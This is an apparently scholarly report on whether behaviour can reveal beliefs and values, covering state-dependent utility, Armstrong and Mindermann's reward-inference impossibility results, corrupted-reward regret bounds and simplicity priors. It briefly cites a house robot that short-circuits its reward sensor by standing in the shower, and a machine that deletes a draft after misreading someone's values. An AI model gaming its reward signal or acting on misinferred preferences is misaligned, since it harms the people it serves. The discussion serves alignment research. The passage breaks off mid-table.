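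It is unclear which outcomes count as "the same in every state", so the analyst has to choose. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a two-state version of an example by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in which the states are exchange rates. Suppose a dollar buys one euro in state A and half a euro in state B. The person values money in proportion to its amount and is indifferent between $100 in state A and $100 in state B. An analyst who treats the dollar as constant concludes that the states are equally likely. A second analyst treats the euro as constant. The person is indifferent between €100 in state A and €50 in state B, since each is worth $100, so this analyst concludes that state B is twice as likely as state A, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

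Both analysts applied Savage's method correctly to the same preferences. The person's choices give no reason to use dollars rather than euros in the analysis, and the person's actual beliefs might match neither result.

### The surgeon's bets

The mathematician Robert Aumann described a more painful case in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes Mr Smith a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has good reason to want his opinion. A decision theorist tries to learn his opinion by offering him bets. If the operation succeeds, $x is worth x to him. The table shows four ways her death might change the money's value to him.

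| If she dies, he becomes | Utility of $x | His belief that the operation fails | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Depends on the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | Constant | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The cautious husband's bets contradict each other. He thinks the operation is 50% likely to fail, and that some other event, which can happen only if his wife lives, is 10% likely. With a prize of $100, a bet on the operation failing is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and a bet on the other event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second bet. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. The ascetic husband no longer wants money if she dies, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

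In these two cases the decision theorist would at least notice that something was wrong, because the bets violate Savage's conditions. But the bets of the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of them. The devastated husband places no value on a bet that pays if his wife dies, so the method assigns her death a probability of zero. He actually thinks she is as likely to die as to survive, and she might agree to the operation because of this mistake.

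Baccelli shows that if someone satisfies all of Savage's conditions and cares at all about what they receive in some event, they give that event a probability above zero. The conditions don't settle anything else about their beliefs, including which of two events they think more likely. This is the one-step identity again, which requires only that the new belief not rule out anything the old one allowed.

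Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes too coarsely. Mr Smith receives either "$50 and she is alive" or "$50 and she is dead", rather than just "$50", and these outcomes could have any utilities. This redescription removes the contradictions, but Savage's method then requires Mr Smith to rank acts that nobody could carry out, such as one that delivers "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation kills her. The redescription also excludes by definition the possibility that utility depends on the state, which insurance economists routinely assume when the state is a person's health.

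Defenders of the usual approach can still say that constant utility is the simpler assumption and predicts Mr Smith's bets just as well. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict his bets, but it doesn't help his wife find out what he believes.

### Choosing a normalisation

One remedy is to choose a convention and state it openly. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler (1991) rescale the utilities so that a first small gain is worth the same in every state, which leaves only one possible set of probabilities. They choose this convention to preserve Kenneth Arrow's classic result that a risk-averse person will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is positive, taking the return on the safe alternative as zero. Without a convention, the probabilities are arbitrary and "expected return" has no definite meaning.

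The downhearted husband is offered an asset that pays $1 if his wife lives and loses $1.50 if she dies. He believes each outcome has probability 0.5, so the expected return is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25. He buys it anyway because money matters half as much to him if she dies, which makes the expected utility 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. The convention misstates his beliefs, giving probabilities of 2/3 that she lives and 1/3 that she dies. With those probabilities the expected return is about 0.17, and Arrow's rule correctly predicts that he buys.

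An investment adviser could use those probabilities, but Karni and Schmeidler say they need not represent anyone's beliefs. The probabilities can even change when the person gets richer, although this gives the person no evidence about how likely the states are.

Karni and Schmeidler also point out that observing people's choices after they learn something new does not identify their beliefs. Two people with different beliefs, and utilities that offset the difference, will update to different probabilities when they learn the same fact but still rank all options alike.

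A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one who always takes the best option. Once it is raining, beliefs about rain no longer matter. With *b* = 1, the person in reading 1 then takes the umbrella 95.3% of the time and the rescaled person 99.9%. But using this difference to tell them apart requires another assumption, that *b* is the same in all weathers. If the person in reading 1 is more careful in the rain, with *b* = 2.5, they also take the umbrella 99.9% of the time.

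### Preferences that no choice could show

Karni and Schmeidler had earlier proposed a more ambitious remedy, which Baccelli explains in detail. The decision theorist first records Mr Smith's ordinary bets, which reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. Next, the theorist asks him to compare lotteries over complete situations, such as a 30% chance of "$100 and she is alive" and a 70% chance of "$0 and she is dead". Because the lotteries specify all the probabilities, his answers depend only on his utilities and not on his own opinion of the operation. The theorist can then divide the products by these utilities to recover his beliefs.

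In the downhearted husband's bets, a dollar if she lives counts twice as much as a dollar if she dies. The lotteries show that the ratio of the utilities is also two to one, so he must think she is equally likely to live or die. The method requires his preferences about money given each outcome to be the same in both parts of the procedure. It can't measure the devastated husband's belief, but it does show that he is indifferent to money if she dies, rather than convinced that she can't die.

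But nobody could ever make the choices in the second step. Mr Smith doesn't face a choice between "$100 and she is alive" and "$0 and she is dead", and he wouldn't face it under other beliefs either, because the comparison treats her survival as certain on one side and her death as certain on the other. The theorist therefore has to rely on what Mr Smith says he prefers.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way, at least when the person cannot influence the events. The argument is strong for the last two husbands. A downhearted man who thinks death has a chance of 1/2 makes exactly the same choices as a man who thinks it has a chance of 1/3 and values money equally either way, so no record of their choices could be used to tell them apart. The argument about the first two is more tentative, and relies on a person whose utility for money is x, −x, √x or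 −√x in four different events. This person's preferences across the events have so little in common that no known method could extract a belief from their choices.

Asking people directly what they believe also goes beyond choices, and is evidence of a different kind.

### Choosers who do not use a single probability

The trade depends on weighing outcomes by one fixed set of probabilities, as everyone has done so far. To see why, suppose the observer rescales utility in each state *s* by a factor w(s). The probability of that state then changes from p(s) to p(s)/w(s), and the new probabilities must add up to one. With two states and a single belief of 50% each, many pairs of factors satisfy this, including the 2.5 and 0.625 of the umbrella example.

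Now suppose that the person uses different probabilities for different options, say a 40% chance of rain when judging one and 60% when judging another. Both sets of new probabilities must add up to one:

0.4/w(rain) + 0.6/w(dry) = 1
0.6/w(rain) + 0.4/w(dry) = 1

The only solution is w(rain) = w(dry) = 1, so the observer can't rescale anything. Baccelli proves this for any finite number of states, provided the person uses as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states.

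A person's probabilities can depend on the option because the person can influence the outcome. An archer who will win $100 by missing the target can miss on purpose, so the chance of a hit depends on the bet. The economist Jacques Drèze, who studied such cases from 1961 on, held that only this kind of influence could separate beliefs from utilities. Baccelli disagrees, because caution has the same effect. In the *maxmin expected utility* model, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable one. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60% will use 60% for a picnic and 40% for an umbrella stall, even though they can't influence the weather.

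Mononen illustrates this with the insurance example, using the extreme case of a person who treats every probability of injury from 0 to 1 as possible. They judge a policy by whichever outcome is worse, so they buy cover until being injured with the payout is as good as being healthy without it. Suppose they start with $100, each dollar of cover costs 50 cents, and they buy $40 of it on terms that leave them with $140 if injured and $80 if healthy. Then $140 with an injury must be as good to them as $80 in good health. The expected-utility model cannot provide this comparison between states.

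Mononen finds that a person's choices identify both their beliefs and their utilities when they are uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to them. In a wider class of models, choices identify the beliefs but leave an unknown constant in each state's utility. On this view, the impossibility of identifying both under expected utility is a "knife-edge case" that disappears with a slight departure from the theory.

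The mathematics is correct, but the result is less useful in practice than it seems. An observer has to know that the person is a cautious chooser of this type, and nearly all the methods in the previous section assume expected utility. Small departures from expected utility are also hard to detect. If the person's range of probabilities is 49% to 51%, they equalise the two outcomes only when the price of cover falls in a band about 8% wide, and at other prices they look like someone with a single belief. Baccelli raises two further doubts. The proof assumes that utility doesn't depend on which option the person picked, which is weaker than assuming constant utility but no easier to test. And a range of probabilities inferred from choices seems to mix what the person believes with how much they dislike uncertainty, so part of the original problem remains.

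### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

Economists who estimate preferences usually assume rational expectations, which lets them use the true probabilities in place of people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and add that, with certain restrictions on rewards, it can even make the discount factor identifiable, as Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020.

If the assumption of rational expectations is false, the estimates of desires will be wrong. Suppose that umbrellas do prevent colds, but a person thinks they have no effect and carries one because they like it. An observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that the person dislikes umbrellas and carries one to avoid colds, and the model will fit perfectly. In the seat-belt example, the assumption rules out misinformed drivers, so the government will attribute every unfastened belt to discomfort or indifference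 to injury and never find a reason to run its information campaign.

### Assuming that desires are known

Conversely, an observer can assume the rewards are known and estimate the beliefs. In the simple umbrella model, an observer who knows that *L* = 4, *c* = 1 and *b* = 1 can solve *b*(*qL* − *c*) = 1 to get *q* = 0.5.

Sport is a good place to try this because the rules define success. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players. In the model, the states are the possible scores within a game, the actions are the directions a player can serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues use the players' choices of direction to estimate how the players believe each serve affects their chance of winning.

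Knowing the rewards is not quite enough to identify the beliefs. Suppose a player with *b* = 10 serves wide 73.1% of the time on a point that decides the game, and down the middle otherwise. The log odds are 1, so the player must think that serving wide raises the chance of winning by 1/10, or ten percentage points. Chances of 70% for the wide serve and 60% for the other would fit, as would 55% and 45%. Anderson and colleagues must therefore also restrict the form the beliefs can take.

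An analyst can then compare the estimated beliefs with how often each serve actually wins, and so test whether players have rational expectations instead of assuming that they do. This test relies on the assumption that players want only to win the current game. If a player is saving a sore shoulder, or hiding a favourite serve until later in the match, the analyst would mistake that motive for a false belief about serving. Still, it is much safer to assume that professionals try to win than to make a comparable assumption about why people carry umbrellas.

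### Known goals and competent performance

A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) also assumes that the agent's utilities are known, but adds the assumption that the agent is competent. Levine (2026) explains the theorem for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. An agent makes decisions in an environment described by a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others. The experimenter can intervene, for instance by fixing a variable or hiding some of the agent's observations, and tells the agent about each intervention. The agent's *regret* is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret is small under every intervention, the agent's choices determine an approximately correct causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility. For small regrets the error grows in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact,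 apart from rare coincidences such as ties.

The proof works by finding points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that *L* = 4 and *c* = 1, and that the person always takes the better option. On a randomly chosen fraction α of mornings a machine makes it rain, and on the others the weather takes its course. The person knows α but can't tell in advance which mornings the machine will run. They should start taking the umbrella when the total chance of rain reaches *c*/*L*, or 25%:

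α + (1 − α)*q* = 0.25

If they switch at α = 1/6, then *q* = 0.1. The experimenter repeats this with other mixtures of interventions, and each switching point gives another probability. These probabilities all depend on the known utility. If a soaking really lowered utility by 5, the threshold would be 20%, and the same switching point would mean *q* = 0.04.

Levine uses a thermostat to show why many interventions are necessary. A thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature, so it seems competent. But if it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. A system that keeps succeeding after such changes must somehow respond to how its surroundings work.

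Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove a companion result for agents that pursue goals over several steps. If an agent can handle a large enough variety of these goals, an algorithm can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Levine reports that for goals made of *n* successive sub-goals, the error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This holds even for agents that fail most of the time.

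These results recover the environment's dynamics, not necessarily what the agent believes about them. The agent's competence ensures that its choices fit those dynamics. Someone who expects rain on half of all mornings, when the true figure is 10%, accepts a loss of 1 by carrying an umbrella to avoid an average loss of 0.4. Their regret is 0.6 a morning, and at that level the theorem guarantees little about the model behind their choices. So the results are least informative about mistaken beliefs, which an observer can't look up in the weather records.

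They also don't establish what is inside the agent. Levine notes that the agent's responses imply the recovered model, but the agent need not represent it anywhere. A long enough list of what to do under each intervention would pass the same test. The proof also doesn't establish how much data the method needs, because the experimenter can consult the agent's exact policy without limit. Levine lists a version for limited samples of behaviour as an open problem.

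### An experiment on matched priors and costs

People may not keep beliefs and costs separate. They might instead learn by trial and error which response works, without estimating how likely things are or how bad each mistake is. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) tested this in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. They used different pairs of a prior and a cost function that call for the same behaviour, and called them *metamers*, the word for colours that look the same but consist of different light. They then looked at what happens when one pair replaces the other.

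Readings 1 and 2 would make a suitable pair. Suppose a person has learned from experience that it rains on half of all mornings and that a soaking carries a loss of 4. The chance of rain then falls to 20% and the loss from a soaking rises to 10, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Someone who has learned only how often to take the umbrella can keep doing the same thing, but someone who tracks both quantities has to revise both, and will depart from the best policy for a time if one revision runs ahead of the other. If they notice the new loss first, they will act as if *qL* were 0.5 × 10 = 5 and take the umbrella on 98.2% of mornings. If they notice the new weather first, *qL* will be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and they will take it on 45.0%. Either way, they should return to 73.1% once they have revised both.

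Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that researchers had usually explained in Bayesian terms. In interval timing, people judge short durations. In visuomotor rotation, they make a hand movement and see it displayed at an angle to its true direction. The timing results supported the view that people combine a separate prior and cost function, but the rotation results did not.

The experimenters controlled both the frequencies and the costs, and their evidence came from how people behaved when that pair changed. Once behaviour had settled, a record of it would again fit every pair in the set, even in the timing task. In the rotation task, an analyst could still fit a prior and a cost to people's movements, perhaps very well, but the two numbers might not correspond to anything people had learned separately.

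## Splitting behaviour into a decision procedure and a reward

As in the rotation task, an observer who assumes the wrong decision procedure may still fit the behaviour well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. An observer who thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

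Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if we don't assume a decision procedure, behaviour alone is not enough to learn both the procedure and the reward.

### Procedures and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a decision procedure as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *p*(*R*). The function specifies how the person would behave under every possible reward function, including those they don't have. The observer knows only the policy π that the person follows. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with that policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

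For simplicity, the proofs assume that each policy assigns a single action to each state and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. The policy covers every situation the person could be in, including ones where somebody manipulates them.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a very simple agent that presses one button over and over until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a second button instead. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes what it enjoys, and it acts rationally throughout. We already know the agent's entire program, so more data about its behaviour wouldn't tell us which interpretation is right.

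### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a procedure *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. Second, for any procedure *p* and any policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function *R* with *p*(*R*) = π.

To prove the first part, let *p* return π for every reward function, including *R*. The second part only restates what it means for *p* to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it shows that behaviour does not restrict the reward function. Behaviour rules out only procedures that could never produce the observed policy, such as one that always leaves the umbrella at home.

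With two kinds of morning and two actions, there are four possible policies. Suppose the person has one of two reward functions, one for disliking rain and one for liking it. A decision procedure assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 procedures and 32 procedure-reward pairs. Observing the person's policy eliminates three-quarters of these pairs, but the 8 that remain include 4 with each reward function, so we still can't tell whether the person likes rain.

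### Three degenerate pairs

Most procedures in that count are arbitrary tables that nobody would propose as a theory of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore construct three compatible pairs that are easy to describe and exist for any policy.

Suppose a person takes an umbrella on cloudy mornings and leaves it on clear ones. Getting soaked has a reward of −1 and carrying the umbrella has a reward of −0.25, the same four-to-one ratio as in reading 1 of the umbrella example. The person correctly believes that the chance of rain is 50% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones. The top row of the table gives the resulting average rewards, and the other rows give rival explanations.

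| Procedure | Cloudy, take | Cloudy, leave | Clear, take | Clear, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: picks the better option | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed ordinary: picks the worse option | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

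Every row leads to the same behaviour.

The *indifferent* procedure returns the observed policy for any reward function, so we can pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. This pair describes a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed routine, and it predicts that routine exactly. A model of a rational agent with zero reward is also compatible with the routine, but only because it is compatible with any behaviour.

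The *greedy* procedure considers only the immediate reward of each action. It reproduces the person's behaviour when paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does in that state and 0 for anything else. Under this account, the person takes the umbrella on cloudy mornings because they want to do so for its own sake, with no further interest in staying dry. If the person's choices vary, a softmax chooser reproduces them when the reward for each action is the log of the probability that the person takes it.

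The *anti-greedy* pair reverses the sign of both the decision procedure and the reward. The reward function penalises whatever the person does, and the decision procedure always picks the action with the lowest reward.

The indifferent and greedy pairs also imply that the person loses nothing by their own standards and so never makes a mistake, while the anti-greedy pair implies that they lose 1 every morning. Nobody who knows people would accept either conclusion about the person's competence, but both are consistent with the record of mornings.

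### Reversing both parts

The bottom row of the table applies the same change of sign to an explanation that we might actually believe. For any procedure *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed procedure −*p* by

−*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*)

It takes a reward function, flips its sign, and then does what *p* would do. If (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the policy, so is (−*p*, −*R*), because the signs cancel:

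−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π

Reading 4 of the umbrella example was an instance of this reversal. The reversal keeps every detail of the original, including its biases. If *p* describes someone who is careless on Mondays and overestimates the chance of rain, then −*p* describes someone with the opposite tastes who also overestimates the chance of rain, and who acts against those tastes a little less reliably on Mondays. A better psychological theory therefore also has an equally detailed reversed version.

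A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a single choice is enough to reject the reversed reading. That morning the commenter had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of hurting themselves, even though the reversed reward function ranks the injury higher. Armstrong replied that rejecting any specific reward function is easy, but that a huge number of others remain, and picking out the right one takes far more information.

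The reply is correct but concedes too much. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the injury and reliably does the opposite of what they want, so it predicts the sandwich. The commenter rejects it because they assume that people in kitchens mostly do what they want, which is an excellent assumption but not one that the sandwich supports.

### More environments do not remove the reversal

Amin and Singh showed that if a person's decision procedure is known, observing them in sufficiently varied environments can remove most of the ambiguity in their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add a further source of ambiguity, the person's unknown rationality. This ambiguity may remain however many environments we observe, and unlike a change in the reward's units, it affects what we conclude would be good for the person.

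To see why, let the procedure depend on the environment *E* as well as the reward, and write the policy as *p*(*E*, *R*). The reversed procedure is −*p*(*E*, *R*) = *p*(*E*, −*R*), so

−*p*(*E*, −*R*) = *p*(*E*, *R*) for every *E*

The two explanations agree in each environment separately, so they agree in all of them together.

In the cold example, the vaccine experiment measured the size of the person's likes and dislikes, but their sign came from the assumption that people choose better options more often. With a known procedure, the person's choices before and after the vaccine implied that *k* = 4 and *c* = 1. The same choices also fit a perverse person with *k* = −4 and *c* = −1, who enjoys both colds and umbrellas but does what someone with the opposite tastes would do. That person also takes the umbrella on 73.1% of mornings before the vaccine and 26.9% afterwards.

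The greedy pair is less robust. If its reward depends only on the person's health and their action, it predicts the same behaviour with and without the vaccine, and the change to 26.9% refutes it. It fits the behaviour only if the reward can also depend on whether the person has had the vaccine. Armstrong and Mindermann allow this, because their states can include anything that affects behaviour, even the person's whole history. An observer who insists that rewards can't depend on the vaccine is therefore excluding the greedy pair by assumption, and that assumption doesn't exclude the reversal.

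### Pooling many people

An observer could also study many people and assume that they share one decision procedure but want different things. Armstrong and Mindermann don't work through this case, so the derivation below is this report's own.

Let person *i* have reward function *R*ᵢ and policy πᵢ, and let everyone use the same procedure *p*, so that *p*(*R*ᵢ) = πᵢ for every *i*. Suppose at least two people behave differently in the same environment.

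Pooling excludes an indifferent procedure, because it returns the same policy for every reward function and so can't produce two different policies. Pooling does not exclude the greedy procedure. If we give each person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, the greedy procedure returns πᵢ for each of them, and the anti-greedy procedure does the same when those rewards are negated. Pooling also does not exclude negating both the procedure and the rewards, since −*p*(−*R*ᵢ) = *p*(*R*ᵢ) = πᵢ for every person.

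Suppose Ann follows the policy in the table and Bob never takes an umbrella. Suppose also that both choose the option with the higher expected reward, and that getting soaked has a reward of −1 for each of them. Bob's behaviour then makes sense if carrying an umbrella has a reward of −0.75 for him. On a cloudy morning, his expected reward is −0.75 if he takes the umbrella and −0.5 if he leaves it. In the reversed account, getting soaked has a reward of 1 for both people, carrying an umbrella has a reward of 0.25 for Ann and 0.75 for Bob, and both always choose the option with the lower expected reward. In both accounts, Bob's feelings about carrying an umbrella are three times as strong as Ann's, but he dislikes carrying one in the first account and likes it in the second.

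The reversal is only one of many survivors. Let σ be any rule that replaces each reward function with another, without ever giving two of them the same replacement, and that can be undone by an inverse σ⁻¹. Define a new procedure by

*p*_σ(*R*) = *p*(σ⁻¹(*R*))

If we assign each person σ(*R*ᵢ), the new procedure undoes the replacement and returns πᵢ. Choosing σ(*R*) = −*R* gives the reversal. So if people share a procedure, pooling shows that those who behave differently want different things, but not what any of them wants, because the reward functions may only be labels that determine which policy the procedure returns.

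Shah and colleagues ran an experiment with much the same structure, using simulated agents instead of people. The agents moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. In each run, all the agents planned the same way, either perfectly or with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. A neural network had to learn both that way of planning and the rewards in each grid at the same time, from 8,000 demonstrations.

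| Starting point of the network | Correct predictions, perfect planner | Share of maximum reward, perfect planner | Share of maximum reward, average over all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| No such training | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The predictions were for new grids with the same rewards but different walls. To get the shares of the maximum, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and counted how much true reward this earned.

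Without the initial training, the network predicted the agents better but learned rewards that were almost useless. Exactly reversed rewards would have sent the optimal planner to the most heavily penalised squares and produced a strongly negative score, so the network may have found some other relabelling. With the initial training, the network started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational, which was true of most of them. The good scores in the top row therefore reflect the benefit of a correct assumption and don't show that the demonstrations determined the rewards.

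### The half-maximal regret bound

Acting on the wrong split can lead to regret under the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take their answer to how large this regret can be from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

Everitt and colleagues consider a machine that learns from a reward signal that may be faulty. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could decide that this reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the reading for baking cakes might be the false one. A *corruption function* turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, we can replace every true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and use a corruption function that undoes this change before applying the original corruption.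 The robot then observes the same signal. This is the same reversal as before, with the corruption function in place of the decision procedure.

By the theorem, if the true reward can be anything, then for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof uses only the reversal. Let *R* be a reward function with the largest possible gap between the best achievable total *M* and the worst achievable total *m*, and let *G* be the total that a helper's policy earns under *R*.

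- Under *R*, the regret is *M* − *G*.
- Under −*R*, the best achievable total is −*m* and the helper earns −*G*, so the regret is *G* − *m*.

The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more. The largest possible regret is also *M* − *m*, which is the regret of someone who does as badly as they can under *R*. The bound is relevant to people because, by Theorem 1, their behaviour rules out neither *R* nor −*R*.

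Suppose a helper decides each morning whether a person takes their umbrella. Under reading 1, taking it is worth −1 and leaving it −2. Under reading 4, taking it is worth 1 and leaving it 2. A helper who always hands over the umbrella has a regret of 0 under reading 1 and 1 under reading 4. A helper who never does has the reverse, and one who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 under both. No policy has a worst-case regret below 0.5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which is rewarded. A policy that doesn't know which one can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

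*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this result for errors instead of losses. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that relies only on the records picks the wrong action at least half the time in one of those worlds. The method has the same chance of picking a given action in both worlds, and its chances of picking the two correct actions add up to at most one, so they can't both exceed one half. The argument also holds for longer records of the same kind.

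A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) wrote that the regret result in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is essentially Everitt and colleagues' theorem, and that the paper should emphasise its argument about simplicity. This is a fair assessment, because the regret bound adds little once we have the reversal, whereas it was not obvious that a preference for simple explanations would fail to help.

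### The bound and a helper with a prior

The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical guess about what people want goes badly wrong. Most people also don't consider all reward functions equally plausible. A helper who is 99% sure of reading 1 and gives reading 4 the other 1% should hand over the umbrella rather than toss a coin, because handing it over has an expected regret of only 0.01 a morning.

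But the expected regret of 0.01 is only as trustworthy as the 99%. The helper can't have inferred the 99% from the person's behaviour, and observing more behaviour wouldn't correct it if it were wrong.

Everitt and colleagues show that a prior does not guarantee success even when the problem is much easier. They consider a learner that can reach any state and stay there, in a world where high rewards are common and only a few readings can be false. The learner has a prior over the possible worlds and maximises the true reward it expects. After visiting every state, it settles on the one favoured under its prior. There is always another world with the same readings in which that state is the worst. In that world, with ten doubtful states, the learner loses 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step, indefinitely. The proof covers every prior except those that leave the leading states exactly tied. However,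 the result concerns one unlucky world, which may have deserved its low probability under the prior.

Stronger assumptions remove the problem. If the learner can observe each state's reward from five other states, and knows that at most two states give false readings, the majority is always right and the average regret falls to zero over time. These assumptions suit faulty sensors, which fail in particular places, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that they suit systematically irrational people. The reversal illustrates why, since every observation misleads in the same direction and a majority vote therefore returns the wrong answer.

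*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from the same two papers that any method that uses only behaviour must make strong assumptions about how rewards turn into behaviour. If a helper has a prior, those assumptions are part of it.

### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a problem raised by the philosopher David Hume, who complained that writers on morality move without comment from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* explains that philosophers disagree about what he meant, but that the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. In the comparison, behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the person's reward function to the "ought".

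In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) extends the comparison to every method that learns values from human choices. Someone who ranks option A above option B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to influence how an AI system turns out. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and Spizzirri argues that more behavioural data can't resolve the ambiguity.

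The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is looser than it looks. A person's dislike of getting wet is a fact about them, not a claim about what ought to happen. Spizzirri's five possibilities also differ in their facts, so a diary or a frank conversation might help to distinguish them. On the dominant reading of Hume, no collection of facts of any kind would close his gap, whereas the theorems here concern only facts about what people do.

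Some choices could be either a mistake or a preference. Suppose someone carries an umbrella on clear mornings "just in case". They might worry too much, or they might value feeling prepared. Even a full account of their thoughts might not settle which is true, and then the observer has to make an assumption about what counts as wanting something. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the assumptions behind these judgements can't be inferred from behaviour, they conclude that people must already share some of them.

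## Whether simplicity picks out the right split

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a preference often called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the theory that someone carrying an umbrella enjoys getting wet. They consider this a stronger result than the ambiguity itself, because a preference for simplicity lets most other kinds of learning succeed despite similar impossibility theorems.

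### Description length as a prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than one that lists the tosses. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program for one language runs in another if a translator is put in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the object.

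No algorithm can compute K in general. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard proof. If such an algorithm existed, a program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above one million bits. The program would contain little more than the algorithm and the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. But no program that short can print a string with a complexity above one million bits, so the algorithm cannot exist.

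A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit of description halves the probability. All compatible pairs fit the behaviour equally well, so observing it leaves the prior odds between them unchanged.

### What the two propositions prove

Suppose the simplest pair compatible with a person's policy takes *m* bits. Running the procedure on the reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, say 10 bits, so the policy has a complexity of at most *m* + 10. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs of the previous section each add only a line or two, say 20 bits, to a program for the policy. Each of them therefore has a complexity of at most *m* + 30, and at least *m*, because *m* is the minimum for any compatible pair.

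Armstrong and Mindermann show that, in general, the complexity of each of the three degenerate pairs is within some constant *c* of that of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). Reversing (*p*, *R*) to get (−*p*, −*R*) takes only two minus signs, so the complexities of these two pairs also differ by at most *c* (Proposition 8). This applies to every pair, including the *sensible pair*, the one that people would accept as a fair account of what the person wants and where they go wrong. Armstrong adds that the constant does not depend on the person. The description of the policy can be placed entirely in the procedure or entirely in the reward function, and moving it from one to the other changes the total complexity very little.

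Both propositions assume a "reasonable" language, in which these few operations are short. In an early draft of the same paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) accept that somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is exceptionally short. But the designer would first have to know the sensible pair, so the language would already contain the answer that simplicity was supposed to find.

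### From bits to odds

"Within a constant of the minimum" is a much weaker statement than "about equally probable", because a gap of 10 bits means odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

| Gap in bits | Odds in favour of the simpler pair |
|---|---|
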